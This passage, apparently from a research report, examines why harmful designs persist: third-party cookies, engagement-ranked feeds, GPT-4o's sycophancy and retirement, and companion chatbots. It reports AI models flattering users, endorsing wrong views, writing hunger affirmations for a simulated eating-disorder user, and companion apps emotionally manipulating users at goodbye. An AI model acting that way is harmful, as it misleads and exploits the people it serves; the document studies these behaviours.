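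Grib and colleagues found that 265 organisations had registered to use the restricted tools, but only 50 third parties used any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week of their study and 41 in the last. They conclude that the industry had begun to abandon the tools well before Google retired them. However, their study began two months after Google confirmed that cookies would stay, so it cannot show whether companies would have adopted the tools under a firm deadline. Google's own advertising business made little use of partitioned cookies, the one replacement that became popular. Its DoubleClick service set them on about 12 percent of sites and ordinary cookies on about 55 percent.

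The researchers extended their measurements to July 2026 and found little change. That October, Chrome users still had to find the setting themselves to block third-party cookies, as InternetUA's Ukrainian guide *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026) explains.

### Why the cookies survived

In 1997 the advertising networks were only about a year old, so money already invested in tracking cannot explain the first failure. The networks were defending future income. By 2024 giving up the cookies would have cost much more, and much of that cost would have fallen on websites that relied on the higher prices advertisers paid for tracked readers. A website that gave up the cookies alone would have lost income to its competitors, so they were locked in, much as railway gauges are.

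Weak substitutes made it harder for Google to remove third-party cookies, mainly because it had promised to satisfy advertisers first and then agreed with the CMA to measure how removal would affect them. Safari and Firefox changed their defaults without waiting for an equally effective replacement.

Competition law was a more serious obstacle. It added years of consultation, and it still applied when Google proposed to let users decide. But the CMA never ruled that removing the cookies was illegal, and the commitments left the final decision on timing to Google. Removal might have helped Google by weakening its rivals, but it would also have reduced the income from its services for publishers and exposed it to further legal trouble.

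The most convincing explanation is that the companies able to change the default earned money from businesses that wanted to keep it, as Netscape and Microsoft did in 1997 and Google did after 2020. Apple and Mozilla, which did not run large networks selling adverts on other companies' websites, changed their defaults. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because it involves only a handful of companies and Chrome's size also attracted more attention from regulators.

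Grib and colleagues suspect that only regulation could cause a major shift to more private advertising. A law that required every browser to block third-party cookies would take the decision away from Google and give the whole industry one deadline. But it would not resolve the conflict with competition policy, because companies that collect data on their own services, including chatbots that carry advertising, have much less need for third-party cookies. Google would still know more about its users than most of its rivals could learn, so the law would also need to limit how large companies use the data they collect themselves.

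## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Social media companies record what people do in their own apps and use these records to decide which posts each person sees first. Advertising is by far their largest source of revenue (ProMarket, 2025), so they earn more when people stay longer and see more adverts.

Early feeds simply showed the newest posts from the accounts a person followed. A feed ranked for engagement puts first the posts that the person is most likely to react to. For each post, software trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that this user will like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The company gives each reaction a weight, and the post's score is

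score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the chance of one reaction and each w is its weight. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

None of these reactions shows whether the person was glad to see the post. Someone may read a quarrel for two minutes and wish they hadn't, but the ranking still counts that time as interest. To find out how often this happens, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each of 806 users and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They then asked the users about every tweet, in random order.

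The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the newest tweets and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets users said they wanted. Its tweets were less angry, but mainly because it left out those from the other political side, so giving people what they ask for also has drawbacks. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a company would have far more. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that news feeds put together by young adults were less like an engagement-maximising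 feed than random selections were.

### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. Three years later Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal internal documents showing that the company had also been worried about a fall in comments and other activity.

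The documents included a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Leaving out the adjustments for how well people knew each other, two invented posts might score as follows:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| An insult to a political party | 5% | 4% | 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 |

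The insult goes first, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo.

Facebook's data scientists found this happening on a large scale. One internal memo said the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", including politics and news. Publishers and politicians had noticed what the system rewarded. A Polish party told Facebook that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. This is the party's own estimate, but it suggests how a ranking rule can become entrenched as the people who write posts adapt to it.

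One of several remedies staff proposed was to stop boosting posts that the software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health posts in 2020, but according to notes of a meeting with Zuckerberg, he would not extend the change if it materially reduced interactions. Another proposal concerned the weight of the angry-face reaction, which had once counted as much as five likes. Staff had found that posts attracting this reaction were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020. According to documents reported by the Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

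The angry-face weight was not locked in, because Facebook could remove it with no visible downside. The boost for reshares was harder to give up because it produced activity the company wanted.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

Users who dislike a platform's ranking can leave, but they usually have to leave alone. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much leaving alone matters to US college students, recruited through a survey company in the summer of 2023. The main results come from 371 TikTok users, 336 students who did not use TikTok, and 235 Instagram users.

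Each user first chose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for various sums, while other students kept using theirs. A computer would then draw a random offer. A student selected for the study would deactivate only if the offer was higher than the lowest sum they had said they would accept, and would receive the full offer. Overstating that sum could not raise the payment, but it could make the student miss an offer they would have wanted to take.

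The researchers then described a mass deactivation, which they would carry out if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked for each user's price again, telling users to suppose that all the other participants had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked whether users would want payment, or would pay, to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own.

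| Average for users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

These answers are consistent because quitting TikTok while everyone else stays is different from TikTok not existing. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user values being on it along with everyone else at −$24, and being off it while everyone else stays at −$79, which is $55 worse. So the user stays, but would pay for everyone to leave. The equivalent loss from being left out of Instagram is $53.

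This is an unusual network effect. In Arthur's model, each new adopter makes the popular technology better for the next, but each new social media user also makes it worse to stay away. That attracts people just as strongly without making anyone better off. UNSW (2026) describes a similar theory, in which such platforms are like parties that people attend only because others are going. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point out that a company can therefore increase demand by making life harder for non-users. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts.

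The amount students wanted for leaving TikTok fell from $55 to $39 when others were asked to leave too, which is the ordinary kind of network effect. Oddly, they still wanted $39 to leave an emptier TikTok, even though they would have paid to get rid of it altogether. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy belonging to an exclusive group. Students may also have doubted that the others would leave.

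The method is less reliable when participants doubt that the mass Instagram deactivation will happen. Students put the chance at about 45 percent, so many were answering a question they thought was hypothetical. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, which suggests that doubt led the results to understate students' dislike of it.

A more serious weakness is the makeup of the sample. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who value a platform highly had more reason to refuse. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. The participants were also all students, and about two-thirds were female.

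The survey answers do not match the payments very well either. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33 percent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the share who preferred a world without it was higher than the share who would pay. The share of trapped users is therefore uncertain, though even the lowest of these figures is about a third. A general dislike of technology does not explain the results, because only 5 percent of students asked about map apps preferred a world without them.

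Some of the researchers have since started a company based on the idea, Nomo, which encourages groups to take time off social media together. Their financial interest, like Dvorak's patent, is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. A repeat could also separate the effect of the platform from that of its ranking, since students might find it just as hard to leave an Instagram that showed the newest posts first.

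### Changing the feed and keeping the platform

Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers led by William Brady used this to assign 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts for engagement, one showed the newest first, and one ranked toxic posts and people who posted constantly lower.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with the newest-first feed. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

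A better alternative therefore exists for users, but it might not suit a company with advertising income to lose, which Bluesky did not have. When academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave users newest-first feeds in 2020, people used the platforms less. Companies seem to keep the engagement ranking simply because it earns more. It is the users who are stuck, and this protects the ranking because people who dislike it rarely leave.

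Changing a ranked feed may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked one increased people's use of X and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed.

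Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers found that this was probably because the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing because they still followed them after the ranking was switched off. This is a form of path dependence within a single person's feed. The evidence is not conclusive, because only about a quarter of participants had started with the newest-first feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently from everyone else.

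### The case that the harm is small

The same experiment gives sceptics some support. Switching the ranking on or off did not change people's hostility towards the other party, or their wellbeing. The 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram also found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this was to be expected if the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off, but that does not explain why they found no increase in hostility when they switched it on.

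Evidence about young people's mental health is just as disputed. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. The average effect can be small even when a minority is seriously harmed, as with lead, but researchers still have to show that this minority exists and that the feed caused the harm.

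Much of this research measures time spent on screens or on social media as a whole, so it is weak evidence about ranking. The experiments that isolate ranking have lasted between ten days and six months and usually involve adults. They also change the feeds of a small share of users while everyone else keeps writing for the old system, so they would miss an effect like the one the Polish party described. There is strong evidence that engagement ranking promotes angry content, but much weaker evidence that it makes people ill or makes them hate each other.

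### Legal immunity and closed data

This uncertainty exists partly because US law gave companies little reason to disclose what they knew. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 with message boards in mind. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that this immunity also covered Facebook's choice of what to recommend. Judges could therefore dismiss many lawsuits early, before companies had to hand over internal documents. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and fell outside the immunity.

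Researchers had no right to the data either. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, describes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* how companies withdrew access they had once given voluntarily. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. In 2023, Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Milli and colleagues had used Twitter's data service for their comparison in February of that year. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on its platforms.

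Some researchers have found ways around this. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a method that reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users without the company's cooperation. Over ten days, showing them more or fewer hostile political posts changed their feelings about the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. Researchers can use such methods to measure a feed's effect on volunteers, but not to learn what the company's own tests have found. European law now gives researchers a right to some of the data. Belli notes that chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company can see a conversation.

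### Verdicts and age limits

Lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over the design of the platforms instead of the posts on them. In the main test case, a young woman in Los Angeles said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against Meta and YouTube, a day after a verdict in New Mexico's case against Meta, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports.

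The Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The jury held the two companies liable for $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July.

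Meta's 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, so it takes in the $6 million awarded about every twenty minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to thousands of similar claims, since a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. The trial also put internal evidence before a jury, which Section 230 had long prevented. But the verdict covers only one person's injuries, and it requires the companies to pay damages, not to change how they rank feeds.

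Governments have mostly chosen to limit who may use the platforms. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025. By late 2025, nine US states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. An age limit that covers everyone has one advantage over leaving the choice to each family, because a child misses less when their friends are also off the platform. But age limits don't change the feed that people see once they are old enough to join.

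California and New York passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a feed ranked from personal data. The industry group NetChoice challenged California's law in court. A bill in the US Senate, the Kids Off Social Media Act, would bar personalised recommendations for anyone under 17. All three measures would still let companies rank adults' feeds for engagement.

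## GPT-4o: a flattering model and the attempts to withdraw it

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, much as social media companies rank posts by people's reactions. A thumbs-up is a clearer sign of satisfaction than time spent on a post, but people also approve of answers that simply agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It became a public issue with GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to the model within days, but it needed two attempts over six months to retire the model itself.

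### How approval becomes flattery

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then use its scores to adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the people comparing answers favour agreement, the reward model will give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

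Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They found that, other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, though people also favoured truthful answers. Chatbots of the time backed down easily when users questioned their answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

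Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 55 percent of the time. A standard reward model converts this into a difference in score, Δ, for which 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) = 0.55, so Δ is about 0.2. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and the chatbot agreed with probability p before training, it will afterwards agree with probability

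p·e^(βΔ) / (p·e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

| Training pressure (β) | Chatbot that agreed 20% of the time | Chatbot that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 40% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |

If a chatbot almost never endorses falsehoods, training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. The models gave agreement a higher score than correction on roughly 30 to 40 percent of these prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

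Raters may be less to blame than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but often when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Where users made invalid moral claims, the margin ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one dataset to 2.3 points against it in another.

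The dataset with the 23-point margin came from a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they share the mistakes in the prompt. The datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this idea. The idea matters for ChatGPT because a user who clicks the thumbs-up button is judging a reply to their own message.

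### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

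The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and they released the update.

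The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

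This account comes entirely from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check the training data. The account is plausible because it reflects badly on the company and fits the mechanism researchers had described. The small user trial was bound to miss the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like being flattered.

A lack of tests is a poor excuse for missing the sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues had published theirs, with the code, eighteen months earlier. OpenAI says it has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

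### What flattering advice does to people

OpenAI restored a less flattering version of GPT-4o, but versions from before the faulty update were sycophantic too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they ran the tests from March to August 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

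The researchers gave the models about 3,000 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent for the models. As Lee (2026) points out in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, the paper's headline figure of "49% more often" is a gap in percentage points. The models endorsed people more than twice as often as humans did. These rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which made up most of a typical model's answers. The researchers report that the pattern held when they counted the answers in other ways.

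They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder describes someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human commenter explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

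Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effect of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to support or to criticise them.

| Effect of flattering replies compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
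|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

In letters to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, and in the live chats they said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. People judged the dispute no differently when the tone was warm rather than neutral, or when they were told that the reply came from an AI.

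The comparison exaggerates what a better chatbot could achieve. The critical model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", not to give balanced advice. The researchers deliberately chose real conflicts that were ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The experiments also measured intentions after one conversation and did not track who later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

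*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its standard settings. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and wanted to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The standard chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

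### Why companies have little reason to stop

If users act on these stated preferences, a company that makes its chatbot more willing to disagree will lose users to rivals that do not. The company may never attribute the loss to honesty, because it will see only a fall in satisfaction scores. Much of the benefit of a more honest chatbot would go to people who are not its customers, such as the friend who receives the apology. Users are also poorly placed to demand a change. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering model as objective or fair.

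This only partly resembles the deceptive equilibrium in patent medicines. A chatbot that gives good advice is worth more than it costs, and businesses that use chatbots for accounting or programming have reason to pay for accuracy. The April update also shows that users will complain when flattery is obvious. Their complaints put much more pressure on companies to remove flattery that people notice than flattery that people mistake for good judgment.

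### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers.

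*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend or companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Other users had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o and built their work around it.

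Both are switching costs, and a user can face both. Attachment is the more unusual, because a rival cannot easily replace a particular personality, as makers of companion apps had already discovered.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the average user. Many praised the model's creativity, and others objected mainly to losing the choice of model, so the posts also do not show that people were attached to flattery in particular. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that about 15 percent of posts in a larger collection concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

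Attachment could still make regulation harder. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators effectively lose the chance to control such a model's behaviour once attachment has spread. This is Collingridge's dilemma, except that users' feelings, rather than factories and equipment, make the technology hard to change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A model can have this effect without being designed to, because users who feel understood will defend it without being asked.

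On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 500,000 people. If most users were on free accounts that did not offer GPT-4o, the percentage also understates demand among those who could choose it.

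Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. This time OpenAI went ahead and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Developers could still use it in their own products through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI said it had kept the model for six months because subscribers wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred its conversational warmth. It used their feedback to give the newer models more personality and to let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth may be hard to separate from sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Some of what made GPT-4o risky may therefore have survived in its successors, although OpenAI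 says it trains them to avoid sycophancy.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in the Japanese corporate incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, still listed them as ongoing in autumn 2026. It also lists an August 2025 suit by the parents of a 16-year-old boy, who allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

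These are allegations, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments cannot settle them, because they showed a weaker wish to apologise, which is very different from suicide. If the cases reach trial, they could reveal what OpenAI's staff knew before the release, just as the Los Angeles trial revealed Meta's internal evidence.

Claims against OpenAI have since broadened. On 14 October 2026, eight US states announced lawsuits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta. These suits do not depend on GPT-4o, so its retirement will not end the legal pressure.

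### Measuring sycophancy in late 2026

In early tests, researchers asked a model the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Cheng and colleagues instead compared models with human advisers. Both methods have trouble when the user is right, because agreeing with a correct statement is a good answer.

A test published by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in October 2026 first classifies each claim a user makes, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. Another AI model then rates the chatbot's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The test counts a reply as sycophantic only if the claim needed correction and the chatbot failed to challenge it. The grading model agreed with human judges on about 92 percent of 299 examples. The full test has 3,298 messages, which vary in how much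 is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement.

The researchers ran it on 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised the rate, even when that conversation came from a different person. A long stretch of unrelated analysis lowered the rate slightly. Sycophancy therefore remains a general problem, and what a chatbot knows about its user can make it worse.

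That finding complicates one of OpenAI's remedies. After the April update, the company promised more personalisation so that users could choose how ChatGPT behaves. Choosing a blunter style may well help, but storing a profile of the user seems to make sycophancy worse. The profile also gives people a reason to stay, because a rival's chatbot would not have it. If companies compete by storing more about their users, both sycophancy and the difficulty of switching could increase.

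Reducing sycophancy seems technically easy. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8 percent. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the advantage and keep the chatbot's agreement at 20 percent. Building a detector reliable enough to apply the penalty is difficult, since a chatbot can endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and training may lead to endorsements that the detector misses.

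### Was GPT-4o locked in?

The April rollback is good evidence that a company can remove a sycophantic design quickly, but it was an easy case. Users had had only a few days to build routines or friendships around the new version, and the previous version was ready to restore. By August, people had been using GPT-4o for fifteen months. OpenAI could still change the model overnight, but when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o, it gave in to users' objections within a day.

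OpenAI could still have refused to bring GPT-4o back in August despite the protests, just as it refused to keep it in February. The main consequences would probably have been bad publicity and some cancelled subscriptions. Keeping the old model for paying customers was more profitable. The six months also gave people time to switch models, and by OpenAI's figures nearly all of them did. The delay was short compared with the decades that leaded petrol lasted, and it ended because one company controlled the product and had a newer one to offer.

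The incentive to flatter outlasts any one model, because every company faces it if its users can switch to a more agreeable rival. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this and suggest that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. Such an audit could have caught the problem with the April update, which satisfied users in the trial and raised doubts only among a few testers.

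## Companion chatbots: revenue from emotional dependence

Many users grew attached to GPT-4o even though OpenAI sold it as a general assistant, whereas makers of companion chatbots sell emotional attachment as the product. These chatbots keep a consistent character and have an ongoing relationship with the user, who may treat them as a friend, a mentor or a spouse. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best-known apps.

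Basic conversation on Replika is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists subscription prices of $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make voice calls and choose a relationship such as partner or spouse. Users could also pay to change the chatbot's looks and personality. Several other companion apps show adverts, so they earn more when people chat for longer.

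Subscription income depends heavily on how long people stay. If the same share of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscription lasts one month divided by that share. At Replika's monthly price, the average subscription brings in about $100 over five months if 20 percent cancel each month, and about $200 over ten months if 10 percent do. A company can halve cancellations, and so double its income per subscriber, either by improving the product or by making it painful to leave.

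As with GPT-4o, attachment makes users less willing to switch. In a survey of 101 Replika users, people felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Losing Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both groups came from online communities of Replika users, so they probably represent the most committed customers. Attachment also does not keep everyone, since companion apps lose many of their users over time.

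### How the apps answer a goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, so the company can tell when it is about to lose their attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each app. After four exchanges, the simulated user said it was leaving, and two researchers classified the app's reply.

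Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 replies. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. It focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back by force.

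These replies are a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices against their own interest. It is less clear who is responsible for them. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users create many of the characters on such apps, so a possessive character may reflect the taste of the user who created it. That explanation doesn't apply to Replika, and Flourish shows that a developer can avoid such replies.

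To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a conversation with a fictional app and rated how much they wanted to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
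|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begging the user not to go | 42 seconds | 70 |

The hint worked best. It kept people in the chat six times as long as the neutral farewell, and they sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. Yet it did not increase their wish to quit. As with flattery, customers are more likely to leave over manipulation they notice, so a company that tracked cancellations would have reason to drop the begging and the grabbing, but not the hint.

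People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on attachment. But people stayed only about 80 seconds longer, in a single conversation with a chatbot they had just met. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of people said again that they were leaving. The experiments do not show that these tactics keep anyone subscribed for longer.

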